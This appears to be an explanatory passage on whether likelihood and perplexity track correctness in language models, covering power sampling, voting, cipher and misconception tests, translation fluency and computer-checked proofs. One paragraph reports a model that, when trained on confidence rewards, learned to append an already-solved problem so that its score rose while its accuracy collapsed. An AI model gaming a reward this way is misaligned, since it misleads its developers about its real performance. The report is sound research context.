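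Ramesh and colleagues measured accuracy with FActScore, which splits a text into small claims and calculates the percentage supported by a reliable source, in this case the real Wikipedia article. On 231 science topics, the version with the looser of two privacy settings often had a lower average perplexity than the ordinary version, but it was less accurate, with an average FActScore of 53.6 percent compared with 56.1 percent.

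The difference of 2.5 percentage points is small, though statistically significant. A language model also did the checking, and its judgements about whether the source supported a claim agreed only modestly with those of human annotators. The annotators, five computer science students, looked at articles about AI. Among the articles with higher FActScores, they gave the ordinary model's claims an average truth score of 0.51 and the private model's 0.43. This supports the finding that private training reduced accuracy, but it doesn't test the comparison with perplexity, which used the science topics. The study is good evidence that perplexity can rank two similar models wrongly, but not that it would fail to distinguish a strong model from a weak one.

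Long documents are another exception. Most words in a report are predictable from the sentences just before them, but a question about the report may depend on one detail many pages earlier. Suppose a 10,000-token document contains 20 tokens that a model can predict well only by using distant text. One model gives each of these tokens a probability of 0.5. Another doesn't use distant text and gives each a probability of 0.005. If the two models predict the other tokens equally well, the second model's perplexity is only 0.9 percent higher, for example 8.07 instead of 8.00. Slightly better predictions of the other tokens would give the second model the lower perplexity, even if it failed every question about earlier pages.

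Prins and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Fang and colleagues, *What is wrong with perplexity for long-context language modeling?*, which found that task performance depends on certain key tokens rather than on all tokens. Fang and colleagues proposed a measure, LongPPL, that identifies the key tokens by comparing the model's predictions given a long context with its predictions given a short one. In the example above, a measure restricted to the 20 key tokens would give the first model a perplexity of 2 and the second 200.

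## Interventions that make outputs likelier

Most scored-answer studies compare the probabilities of a model's right and wrong responses. A more direct test is to make the model's likely responses even likelier, which researchers call *sharpening*, and see whether accuracy rises. They can do this with a decoder, which leaves the model unchanged, or by training the model further. Both approaches have raised scores on mathematics problems without using any information about which of the likely responses are right.

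### The power distribution

One way to sharpen a model is to raise the probability of every complete output to a power α greater than one, then rescale the results so that they add up to one:

q(x) = p(x)^α / Σ p(y)^α

This is the power distribution. With α = 4, an output that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. As α grows, nearly all the probability moves to the most likely output.

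The formula looks like temperature, with α in place of 1/T, but temperature applies to one token at a time. Zhang and colleagues show the difference with four two-token texts. The first token is A or B, each with a probability of 0.5. The two texts that start with A have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4, and the two that start with B have 0.25 each. Squaring all four (α = 2) gives 0.01, 0.16, 0.0625 and 0.0625, so after rescaling, the texts that start with A have a combined probability of 0.576. A decoder that only adjusts temperature picks A half the time at any setting, because the two first tokens are equally likely.

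Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, worked out exactly what temperature leaves out. Under the power distribution, the probability of the next token v is proportional to

p(v)^α × Σ p(continuation | v)^α

where the sum covers every way the text could continue after v. Low temperature uses only the first factor. In the tree, with α = 2, the second factor is 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68 for A and 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 for B. It is large when a few continuations hold most of the probability, so the power distribution favours tokens after which the rest of the text is predictable.

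Ji and colleagues give an example of how this could help with reasoning. A model has to add 2 and 2. With a probability of 0.4 it starts a calculation, which gives the right answer 95 percent of the time. Otherwise it guesses, and is right 55 percent of the time. Plain sampling has an accuracy of 71 percent. A temperature of 0.25 makes guessing even more common and raises accuracy only to 74 percent. The power distribution with α = 4 makes the calculation more likely, because its outcome is more predictable, and raises accuracy to 86 percent. But if we swap the right and wrong answers, plain sampling is right 29 percent of the time and the power distribution only 14 percent.

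### Karan and Du's sampler

Calculating the power distribution directly would require adding up the probabilities of every possible output. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, avoided this with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio between two probabilities. Their sampler generates a block of 192 tokens at a temperature of 1/α. It then picks a random position in the text so far, regenerates everything from there to the end of the block, and either keeps or rejects the new version. After ten such attempts, it moves on to the next block.

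The rule for keeping a rewrite has a simple form, because the sampler writes its drafts at a temperature of 1/α. For each rewritten position, let S be the sum of p(v)^α over all possible next tokens v. The sampler keeps the new version with probability

min(1, product of S along the new version / product of S along the old one)

S is close to 1 when the model is almost certain of the next token and much smaller when many tokens are plausible. In the tree, the sampler would always accept a move from B to A but would accept a move from A to B only 74 percent of the time (0.5/0.68). It therefore drifts towards texts where the model was more certain of the next token as it went along.

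These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, on the competition problems of MATH500:

| Method | Accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 49.6% | Karan and Du |
| Most probable of 32 responses | 68.4% | Ji and colleagues |
| Temperature 0.25 | 69.0% | Karan and Du |
| Power sampling, α = 4 | 74.8% | Karan and Du |
| Reinforcement learning on checked answers | 78.5% | Karan and Du |
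| Plain vote among 16 responses | 78.9% | Ji and colleagues |

Power sampling scored 25.2 points higher than plain sampling, but lowering the temperature alone gained 19.4 points with almost no extra computation. Some of that gain probably comes from avoiding absurd tokens, which is weak evidence on whether likelier reasoning is better. The choice of baseline also helps explain why Zenn and Geiping found no reliable gain, since they compared decoders against low-temperature sampling.

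The remaining 5.8 points amount to 29 of the 500 problems. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in their own *Reasoning with Sampling*, ran both methods eight times and found a similar gap, with averages of 68.3 and 73.1 percent. They also improved the sampler by rewriting mostly from positions where the model's entropy has just jumped. A random position usually falls in the middle of a calculation, so rewriting from there changes details but keeps the same approach. In their test, 16 rewrites from each position after a jump produced more varied final answers than rewrites from positions with little or no jump. The new sampler aims for the same power distribution and scored 79.0 percent, so Karan and Du's figure probably understates what the distribution can achieve on these problems.

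More sharpening is not always better. Karan and Du got their best results with α = 4, and Ji and colleagues found that 4 or 5 worked well but 8 was too strong. Choosing the most probable of 32 responses was no better than sampling at low temperature. The likelihood trap is a similar pattern, but in human ratings rather than accuracy.

Power sampling also takes much more computation than plain sampling. Karan and Du's sampler generates about nine times as many tokens, and Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) found in *Power-SMC* that it took 16 to 28 times as long on MATH500. Their alternative generates 64 drafts in parallel and periodically replaces weak drafts with copies of strong ones. It took 1.5 to 3.1 times as long as plain sampling and was slightly more accurate than Karan and Du's method.

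In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) saved time by leaving blocks alone if the model was confident throughout. They observed that wrong answers tended to have higher total entropy than right ones, which would explain why moving towards certainty helps. But they pooled answers from three benchmarks, so the pattern may largely reflect harder questions having longer and less certain answers. It may not hold between responses to the same question, which are what a sampler chooses from.

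### When a higher exponent helps

The gains vary widely between tasks. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, their sampler doubled Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH500, from 35.9 to 71.9 percent, but raised it only from 29.4 to 30.2 percent on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond. Qwen3-8B, a newer base model, improved more on those questions, from 31.7 to 40.0 percent.

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, proved a theorem that helps explain this variation. Let P be the chance that a response drawn from the power distribution is right, and let δ be the average log-probability of the right responses minus that of the wrong ones, both under the current amount of sharpening. Then

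dP/dα = P(1 − P)δ

Raising α slightly therefore helps on a question exactly when its right responses are, on average, likelier than its wrong ones. If P is 0.5, raising α from 1 to 1.1 increases P by about five percentage points when δ is 2 and decreases it by about five when δ is −2. For very large α, the result depends only on whether the most probable right response is likelier than the most probable wrong one.

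Zenn and Geiping made this comparison between answers to one question and found correlations centred on zero. Only MATH500 had a positive average, and it is also the benchmark on which power sampling has its best-known success. This agreement suggests that the theorem accounts for the difference between benchmarks, but does not prove it, because the studies used different models and decoders.

Even within MATH500, the best exponent varies by question. Xiao and colleagues tried five exponents on 20 questions. One question had its highest accuracy at α = 16, while another was already at 100 percent at α = 2. Average accuracy was 17 points lower with α = 4 for every question than with each question's best exponent. Part of that gap must be noise, because they picked the best exponents after seeing the results.

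Sharpening helps less when developers have already trained a model on checked answers. Ji and colleagues' power sampler improved the scores of one such model, DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, by only one to three points, and low temperature reduced its accuracy on MATH500 from 49.2 to 41.2 percent. Azizi and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B, which developers had trained to reason at length, and found that low temperature reduced its score on short programming problems from 46.8 to 40.8 percent. They suggest that sharpening from the first token makes the model end its reasoning too soon. Their sampler increases α gradually over the first 100 tokens and raised the score to 50.6 percent.

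### Why sharpening can spoil a vote

Self-consistency, the plain vote in the table, scored higher on MATH500 than Karan and Du's power sampling. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, combined the two methods by voting among sharpened responses. They tested this power-weighted voting with three models of four to nine billion parameters on programming, competition mathematics and university physics. It did worse than ordinary voting in seven of the nine combinations of model and subject. The largest loss was for Nvidia's Nemotron model on mathematics, where accuracy fell from 34.1 to 15.7 percent.

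A vote adds up the probabilities of all the paths to an answer, whereas sharpening raises each path's probability to a power separately. Suppose three solutions lead to the right answer, each with a probability of 0.2, and one solution with a probability of 0.3 leads to a wrong answer. The right answer wins an ordinary vote by 0.6 to 0.3. If sharpening raises each probability to the fourth power, the three right paths total 3 × 0.0016 = 0.0048 and the wrong one has 0.0081, so the wrong answer wins with about 63 percent of the probability.

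In that example, sharpening also makes a single response less likely to be right. In other cases, it can make a single response more likely to be right but make a large vote choose the wrong answer. Suppose two right paths have probabilities of 0.2 each, one wrong path has 0.24, and the other 0.36 is spread thinly over many different wrong answers. With α = 4, the right answer's probability rises from 40 to 49 percent because the scattered wrong answers lose almost all their probability. But the main wrong answer rises from 24 to 51 percent, so a large vote would now choose it.

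Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in one setting they examined closely. The probability of a right response rose from 43 to 46 percent, but the right answer went from 13 points more likely than the most likely wrong answer to 7 points less likely.

In their main experiment, they drew eight plain responses to each question and weighted the votes by p³, instead of drawing new responses from the power distribution. In theory, this has the same effect as α = 4 if the number of responses is large enough. With only eight, one response can easily dominate the vote, so the procedure often comes close to choosing the likeliest response. It still beat taking a single plain response in seven of the nine combinations.

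In a separate check, repeated power sampling and weighted voting gave the same answer on 99.55 percent of 1,118 questions. However, the weighted voting in that check used drafts from a power sampler, not plain responses. The check didn't measure how badly a vote among fresh power samples would do on the harder benchmarks.

Yang and colleagues reduced the damage by weighting responses according to their probability rank and limiting the advantage of the top ones. This beat ordinary voting by at most 1.5 points in five combinations and tied with it in one. Probability seems to add a little information to a vote as long as no single response can decide the outcome.

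Xiao and colleagues also used votes, but to choose the exponent α. Their method raises α on a question if the likelier responses also tend to agree with the others, and lowers it if they don't. It reached 81.4 percent on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 78.9 percent for plain voting and 74.8 percent for a single power sample. Plain voting is the fairer comparison because their method also ends with a vote. The method treats agreement as a sign of correctness, so if most responses share a mistake, it may sharpen the distribution towards that mistake.

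### Training a model on its own confidence

Developers can also sharpen a model permanently through training. Training with human feedback ideally produces q = p × exp(r/β) / Z, where r is the reward and β limits how far the model moves from p. If the reward is simply the original model's log-probability for the response, exp(r/β) equals p^(1/β) and the result is

q = p^(1 + 1/β) / Z

This is a power distribution, with an exponent of 4 when β = 1/3. Ideal training with this reward would therefore produce the same responses as a perfect power sampler without the extra computation at each use, but it would also make the same mistakes more likely.

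The formula suggests how such training can collapse. If a developer repeats the process, starting from the new model each time, the exponents multiply, from 4 to 16 to 64. If nothing holds the model to its original probabilities, the best strategy is always to produce the most likely response, even if it is wrong or empty. Rewarding low entropy has a similar problem. A repetition loop has an entropy close to zero, so it would receive nearly the highest possible reward without solving anything.

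Rewarding models for confidence has produced gains. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai et al., 2025) measures confidence as the negative of the model's average entropy over next tokens. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao et al., 2025) rewarded a related measure and, on mathematics, matched reinforcement learning with checked answers. In one of its tests, a fixed copy of the original model supplied the confidence scores. The model in training learned to add an already solved problem to its answers, which raised its score while its accuracy collapsed.

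Karan and Du also cite *Spurious Rewards* (2025), in which Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH500 still rose by about 21 points, compared with 29 points for rewards based on correct answers. Random rewards often failed to help models from other families. A random reward contains no information about confidence or correctness, so an improvement in this model after confidence training is weak evidence that its confident answers are right.

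### Rewards from checked answers

A reward based on an answer key or a program's tests can make an unlikely right answer likely. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.3 and a wrong one 0.7, and set β to 1/3 in the formula above. With log-probability as the reward, the right answer's probability falls to 0.3⁴ / (0.3⁴ + 0.7⁴), or about 3 percent. With a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one, its odds increase by a factor of e³, or about 20, and its probability rises to 90 percent. The trained model's probabilities then reflect the answer key, which may be one reason probability was a better guide to correctness in Zenn and Geiping's post-trained models than in their base models.

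Training with checked answers may consist largely of sharpening. Karan and Du trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, a common method that compares the rewards of several responses to the same question. They then measured how likely the trained model's responses were under the base model. The responses clustered where the base model's probabilities were highest, more tightly than responses from power sampling did. We would expect this if training had mainly selected solutions the base model already favoured, though the result doesn't rule out some new solutions.

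The trained model also produced less varied answers. Ji and colleagues drew eight responses to each of 100 MATH500 problems and found that 83 percent of the answers were duplicates after GRPO, compared with 63 percent for their power sampler and 58 percent at low temperature. Azizi and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of 16 responses was right. The GRPO model solved about 90 percent of the problems and power sampling about 98 percent. Training had made single answers more reliable, but apparently the model no longer found some right answers in 16 attempts. Some of the extra problems that power sampling solved may have been lucky, since wrong reasoning can also lead to a right final number.

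Training with checked rewards can reward only the responses that the model produces. If a right answer has a probability of one in 10,000 and the developer draws 16 responses, the chance that any of them will be right is only about 0.16 percent. When all 16 are wrong, GRPO has no difference in reward to learn from. The model can still improve on such a question if training on easier problems makes the necessary steps more probable.

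## Tests with improbable answers and unfamiliar inputs

Sharpening lowers accuracy on a question if the right responses are less likely than the wrong ones. Researchers can create such questions by choosing a task with one right answer and varying how natural that answer is as text. They can also give a model inputs unlike its training data, because there is less reason to trust its probabilities on such inputs.

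### Decoding improbable sentences

A cipher makes a good test because decoding it doesn't require judging which message is plausible. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. One used rot-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, so "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!" People use rot-13 on internet forums to hide spoilers, so both models had probably seen many examples.

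The researchers took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" For a less probable set, they had another language model replace some words with unlikely but grammatical ones of the same length, as in "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" For the least probable set, they shuffled the words of the second set's sentences, as in "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-2 assigned about the same probability to the encoded texts in all three sets, so the sets differed mainly in how probable the right answers were.

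GPT-4 did far worse when the right answer was improbable, both on the cipher and on two other word games:

| Task | Probable answer | Improbable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing the order of words | 97% | 53% |
| Translating Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |

Processing text as tokens instead of letters can't explain the gap, because both models spelled more than 99 percent of 1,000 words correctly in a separate test.

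Shuffled sentences are odd in several ways at once, so McCoy and colleagues also changed one word in each probable sentence to a similarly spelled but unlikely word. Both models wrote the likelier word more often than the correct one. GPT-4 decoded "a bridge of their owl" as "a bridge of their own", and turned a plan to collaborate with "otters" into one to collaborate with "others". These wrong answers read better than the right ones and would almost certainly have a lower perplexity under an outside model, so someone choosing between the two versions by fluency would pick the wrong one.

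### Why probability affects a mechanical task

McCoy and colleagues explain these errors with Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

For a cipher, the first factor on the right measures how well a decoded sentence fits the encoded letters, and the second measures how common the sentence is as text. If a model knew the cipher perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every sentence but one, and the second wouldn't matter. A model with imperfect knowledge gives several sentences some chance of fitting, so the more common ones have an advantage. The rule describes the problem the model has to solve, but the model doesn't have to carry out this calculation internally.

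One of the altered sentences was "Well, if they don't code, so be it", where the original had "come". Suppose the surrounding words make "come" 1,000 times as probable as "code". If the model decodes the cipher well enough that the encoded letters fit "code" 50 times better, "come" is still 20 times as probable. If the letters fit "code" 10,000 times better, "code" is 10 times as probable. A model that is better at decoding the cipher will therefore make fewer such mistakes, but it could still get a sufficiently improbable sentence wrong.

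The rule also predicts that a model will rely more on common text when it knows a task less well. GPT-4's attempts at rot-10, a rarely used cipher, differed from the right answers by an average of 68 single-character edits, compared with 3 for rot-13. Many of the rot-10 attempts were famous quotations. For a message about a doctor of humanities who had founded a university, GPT-4 produced the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech, which was fluent but had almost nothing to do with the input.

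Some errors came from the prompt instead. GPT-4 decoded "The definition of a donor" as "The decryption of a cipher", presumably because the instructions had mentioned decoding and ciphers. McCoy and colleagues note that words like "decryption" and "cipher" are rarer in general than the correct ones, so their overall frequency can't explain these errors. But these words are more likely after a prompt about ciphers.

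The probability of the input mattered less. When GPT-4 encoded sentences in rot-13, its accuracy was 21 percent for probable sentences and 11 percent for improbable ones, while GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference.

### Common and rare tasks

Models also do better on tasks that are common in their training text. GPT-4 sorted lists of words into alphabetical order with 80 percent accuracy, but into reverse alphabetical order with only 32 percent. In a large collection of web text, mentions of alphabetical order are about 150 times as common as mentions of reverse alphabetical order. Mentions of ascending and descending order are about equally common, and GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in both directions, with accuracies of 82 and 80 percent. This makes it less likely that GPT-4 did worse on reverse alphabetical order simply because sorting backwards is harder.

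Arithmetic showed the same pattern. GPT-4 was right 33 percent of the time when asked to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it was never right when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31. The gap remained when McCoy and colleagues chose inputs that gave the same answers in both tasks, so the probability of the answer can't explain it.

All these tests used short prompts that asked for an answer without step-by-step reasoning. They are good evidence that improbable answers and rare tasks were harder for the models of 2023, but not that the models could not get them right.

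### Reasoning models on the same tasks

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, still showed this bias, although reasoning should reduce it by letting a model decode a message letter by letter before writing the sentence. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the experiments with o1-preview in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47 percent for the least probable answers to 92 percent for the most probable. It did much better than GPT-4 on both, but the gap between its highest and lowest accuracy was 45 percentage points, compared with 38 for GPT-4.

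OpenAI hid o1-preview's reasoning but reported how many tokens it used. On all four tasks where McCoy and colleagues varied the answer's probability, the model tended to use more tokens when the right answer was improbable. It also used far more tokens to form acronyms from the second letter of each word than from the first, although its accuracy was 99.9 percent on the rare second-letter version and 100 percent on the common first-letter version. Token counts can therefore show that a task is harder for a model even when its accuracy is almost unchanged.

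The accuracy gap between common and rare tasks largely disappeared with o1-preview, but it returned when the tasks became harder. When every word in a list began with "i", the model was much better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse alphabetical order. It was also better at decoding improbable sentences in rot-13 than in the rarer rot-12.

McCoy and colleagues suggest two ways the bias could persist despite reasoning. The model still writes its reasoning one token at a time, so a probable word can replace the right one at any step. It may also compare several lines of reasoning and choose one because its conclusion sounds plausible. Running the decoding as a computer program would avoid both problems, because the program shifts letters regardless of what they spell.

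Newer models make fewer mistakes on simple tasks of this kind, so the effect has fewer chances to appear. In one of the 2023 examples, GPT-4 counted 30 letters correctly but also answered "30" when there were 29, a less common number in text. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) includes a letter-counting test of six recent models, with 3,000 attempts at each of two settings. The models made 590 errors without reasoning and 20 with high reasoning. The two Claude models made none at either setting. The test has only five different items, and it is evidence that counting has improved, but not that models which still make mistakes have stopped favouring common numbers.

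### Popular misconceptions

The right answer to an ordinary question may be improbable because many people repeat a wrong one. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that invite such mistakes. One is what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, and a popular but false answer is that you will get arthritis. The best model tested, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58 percent of the questions, compared with 94 percent for people.

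Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones from the same family, as we would expect if larger models had learned popular beliefs more accurately. But smaller models gave vague or irrelevant answers more often, and these counted as truthful if they made no false claim. In a second version of the test, Lin, Hilton and Evans avoided this problem by comparing the probabilities models gave to true and false answers written in advance. Larger models still did worse, but they did better on control questions with similar wording and no associated misconception, so the form of the questions was probably not the cause.

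These results don't show how often a model's most likely answer is false in everyday use. The researchers kept more than half of the questions after discarding ones that GPT-3 usually answered correctly, so the collection overrepresents questions that GPT-3 gets wrong.

Further training can make the true answer more probable than the popular one. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report says the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on *TruthfulQA*, but post-training improved it greatly. The post-trained model still sometimes chose the popular answer over the true one. When asked for the surname of an American guitarist named Elvis who is the son of an actor, GPT-4 chose "Presley" instead of "Perkins".

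High scores from later models are hard to interpret. The questions and answers have been public since 2021, so newer models may have seen them in training. Turner and Kurzeja (2025) also showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that simple rules could choose the right option in the original multiple-choice version 79.6 percent of the time without using the question. A model could therefore score well on these 817 questions and still repeat a less famous misconception that nobody has trained it to reject.

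### Longer strings than in training

While the cipher and misconception tests vary the answer, other experiments change the input so that it no longer resembles the training data. Veličković and colleagues did this with parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. The rule is the same at every length, but transformers are known to have trouble applying it to strings longer than those they trained on.

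They trained a small transformer on strings of up to 16 bits for 5,000 steps, saving a copy every 100 steps, and measured each copy's accuracy and its log-perplexity on the right answers. On new strings of up to 16 bits, the correlation between the two was −0.94, so copies with lower perplexity were nearly always more accurate. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, so copies with lower perplexity tended to be less accurate, and the most accurate copy had one of the highest perplexities.

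That copy was also among the most confident. A copy that answers with 99 percent confidence but is right on only 55 percent of long strings would have a log-perplexity of about 2.08 on them, compared with 0.69 for a copy that has learned nothing and gives each answer 50 percent. High confidence improved the score on short strings, where it was justified, but on long strings it meant that each mistake greatly increased the log-perplexity.

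The copying theorem depends on averaging over a long output, but here the model gives a single answer, so averaging can't explain why the errors are hidden. However, the experiment is small. All the copies came from training one kind of network on one artificial task, and the strong correlation on short strings may be partly due to both measures improving during training.

Calculating perplexity in this experiment also requires the right answers, so anyone who could do it could have measured accuracy directly. The result matters more for developers who choose a model by its perplexity on familiar text and then use it on something else. Neither low perplexity on the familiar text nor low perplexity on the long strings would have identified the best copy for long strings.

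### Fluent translations with the wrong meaning

Translation systems can fail in a similar way on text from an unfamiliar field. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles trained German–English systems separately on law, medicine, information technology, the Koran and film subtitles, then tested each on all five. The neural system trained on the Koran translated the subtitle "Schaue um dich herum" ("Look around you") as "Take heed of your own souls", and the one trained on information technology produced "Switches to paused".

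Koehn and Knowles also tested an older kind of system that assembled translations from stored phrases. When trained on medical text, it produced "Schaue by dich around". This is also useless, but any English speaker can see that something went wrong, whereas a reader who knows no German couldn't tell that from reading "Take heed of your own souls".

Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019) found the same contrast in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*. On text from unfamiliar fields, the neural systems mostly wrote good English but lost the meaning, whereas the older systems mostly preserved the meaning in poor English. Fluent translations unrelated to the source were a major reason for the neural systems' poor results. Rating the translations on fluency alone would therefore have favoured the less faithful neural systems.

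The model's own probabilities can still reveal many of these errors. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, had people label more than 3,400 German–English translations for hallucinations and other serious errors. Log-probability per token, which is equivalent to perplexity for this purpose, was the best method they tested for detecting hallucinations without a human translation. It performed about as well as methods that used one.

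A translation can read smoothly and still have a low probability, because the model's probabilities depend on the source sentence, while a reader may judge only the English. If a source sentence has two equally good five-token translations and the model gives each a probability of 0.5, each has a perplexity of about 1.15. If the model's output no longer depends on the source and could be any of 1,000 equally likely five-token sentences, each has a perplexity of about 4. The reader sees one fluent sentence in both cases, but the higher perplexity reflects the larger number of alternatives.

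This signal disappears if the model always falls back on the same stock sentence. If it gives that sentence a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is again 1.15.

Guerreiro, Voita and Martins tested their detector on the kind of text the system was trained on, so their result doesn't show that the detector works equally well on unfamiliar text.

### Perplexity as a detector of unfamiliar inputs

An alternative is to detect unfamiliar input and warn users before they rely on the output. High perplexity may not be a reliable warning sign, even though unfamiliar text should presumably be hard for a model to predict. Veličković and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Nalisnick and colleagues in which image models gave *higher* probabilities to some images from outside their training data than to familiar ones. An input can be highly probable without being typical of the training data, just as a run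 of 100 heads can be highly probable for a biased coin without being typical of its flips.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) tested whether perplexity could detect unfamiliar inputs in summarisation and translation. They trained one model to summarise BBC news articles, then also gave it articles from other news sources, online forum posts and conversations. The perplexities of its summaries overlapped heavily between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so perplexity was a poor detector. One possible reason is that a summariser can copy a sentence from an unfamiliar document, and copied text is easy to predict whether or not it makes a good summary.

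Their own detector uses the network's internal activations instead of its output probabilities. It averages the activations for a text into one vector z and measures how far z lies from the average training vector μ, allowing for the normal variation Σ in the training data:

D(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

A long or unusual document may be far from the average of any collection. The detector therefore calculates the same distance for a broad collection of general text and subtracts it:

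unfamiliarity = D_training(z) − D_general(z)

A high score means the input resembles general text more than it resembles the model's training data. The score detected unfamiliar inputs much better than perplexity did.

Perplexity still helped predict output quality, but it helped less as the inputs became more unfamiliar. Ren, Luo and colleagues got better predictions by ranking the outputs separately by perplexity and unfamiliarity, then adding the two ranks. A user could then discard outputs with poor combined scores. This suggests that low perplexity is more informative when a separate check shows that the input is familiar.

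### Questions about invented names

A question in ordinary English can still be unfamiliar if it concerns someone who doesn't exist. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport "Michael Batkin", an invented person, plays. The model replied that it could find no definite record of him.

They traced this answer to internal activity that favours refusal by default. A familiar name suppresses that activity and allows the model to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the features associated with known answers, the model produced the answer that Batkin played chess. This is strong evidence that these features help determine whether the model answers or refuses, because the researchers changed them directly and kept the question the same.

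The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar to the model but the fact in question is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous image recognition paper written by other people. Karpathy's name was familiar enough to prevent a refusal, and an AI researcher could plausibly have written that paper.

The perplexity of the response may not help much in such cases. Post-training can make a stock refusal very likely, so a correct "I don't know" and a confident made-up answer may both have low perplexity. The study examined only a few prompts in one model, so it explains how some of these errors arise but not how common they are in current systems.

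### A new proof checked by computer

A model can also correctly solve a problem that nobody had solved when its training text was written. OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. The conjecture concerns how waves focus and implies that extreme focusing can't last long.

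InternetUA's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026), a Ukrainian news article on the announcement, reports that mathematicians had proved the conjecture in two dimensions in 2019 and the related Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions in 2025. OpenAI's proof covers every dimension and also settles the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture in full. The models produced the proof on 18 October, and a version in the proof-checking language Lean followed the next day.

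The models could draw on decades of published techniques, but they had no complete proof to imitate. An improbable or unfamiliar problem therefore makes errors more likely but not inevitable. When GPT-4 quoted Hamlet, by contrast, it replaced an unfamiliar message with familiar text.

The Lean version establishes that the proof is correct. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes Lean as a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical proofs. The author writes the theorem and every step of the argument in a formal language, and the software accepts the proof only if each step follows from the definitions, axioms and results already proved. Fluent wording, such as "it is easy to see", cannot make up for a missing step.

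People still need to check that the formal theorem means what they think it does, but that is much easier than checking the proof. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes another OpenAI result, about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, that has a 199-page paper but a nine-line formal statement.

The zeta result was part of a larger release on 6 October, which covered 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI had given the model. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42 percent of the 372, so not every proof had a formal check. Leech and colleagues report that by 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, though they add that repairs are normal in research mathematics. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

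Writing can also make a correct proof look wrong. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, a specialist described one of OpenAI's papers, which explained routine preparation at length and then introduced its crucial idea deep in the text, as if it were obvious. Normally, the specialist would have suspected that the paper was hiding something. But this proof had a Lean version, so the odd emphasis was a fault in the explanation and not a sign of an error. The specialist also complained that the Lean proof didn't help readers understand why the result was true.

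Outsiders can't test whether the model's correct proofs were more probable than its failed ones, because OpenAI hasn't released the model. Even if the correct proofs were more probable, a mathematician would still need to know whether a particular proof was correct, and could check that directly in Lean.

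## Studies of whether readers and automated judges take fluent text for correct text

Most people who read a model's answer have no formal proof to check and can't see the model's probabilities, so they have to judge the answer from its text. Experiments show that they often misjudge it.

### Fluent but wrong translations

In *Fluency Over Adequacy*, Martindale and Carpuat (2018) showed 89 people five news translations and told them that one system had produced all five. The first three were good. For the fourth, 29 people saw a good translation, 32 saw a clumsy one, and 28 saw one that was fluent but wrong. Participants rated their trust in the system after each translation, then saw a human translation of the same passage and could revise their rating.

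The clumsy translation reduced average trust in the system from 3.50 to 2.31, a drop of nearly one standard deviation. The fluent but wrong one reduced it by only 0.21, which was not significantly different from the change in the group that saw a good translation. Average trust in the wrong translation itself changed little after participants saw the human version, from 3.00 to 3.11. Many participants may not have noticed that the two disagreed, and the survey didn't measure whether they did.

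This pilot study had only one example of each kind of error. Half of the people who understood all the good translations failed a simple question about the clumsy one, so they may have lost trust because it was useless to them as well as because it was badly written.

In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a larger study with 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington. The visitors read a fictional Spanish speaker's messages in Spanish and English and chose which of two pictures matched each one, to help her retrace her steps. Two of the four translations contained errors. One turned a message about stepping on letters into "Write letters and signs of many languages", which suggested a picture of handwritten notes instead of a decorated floor.

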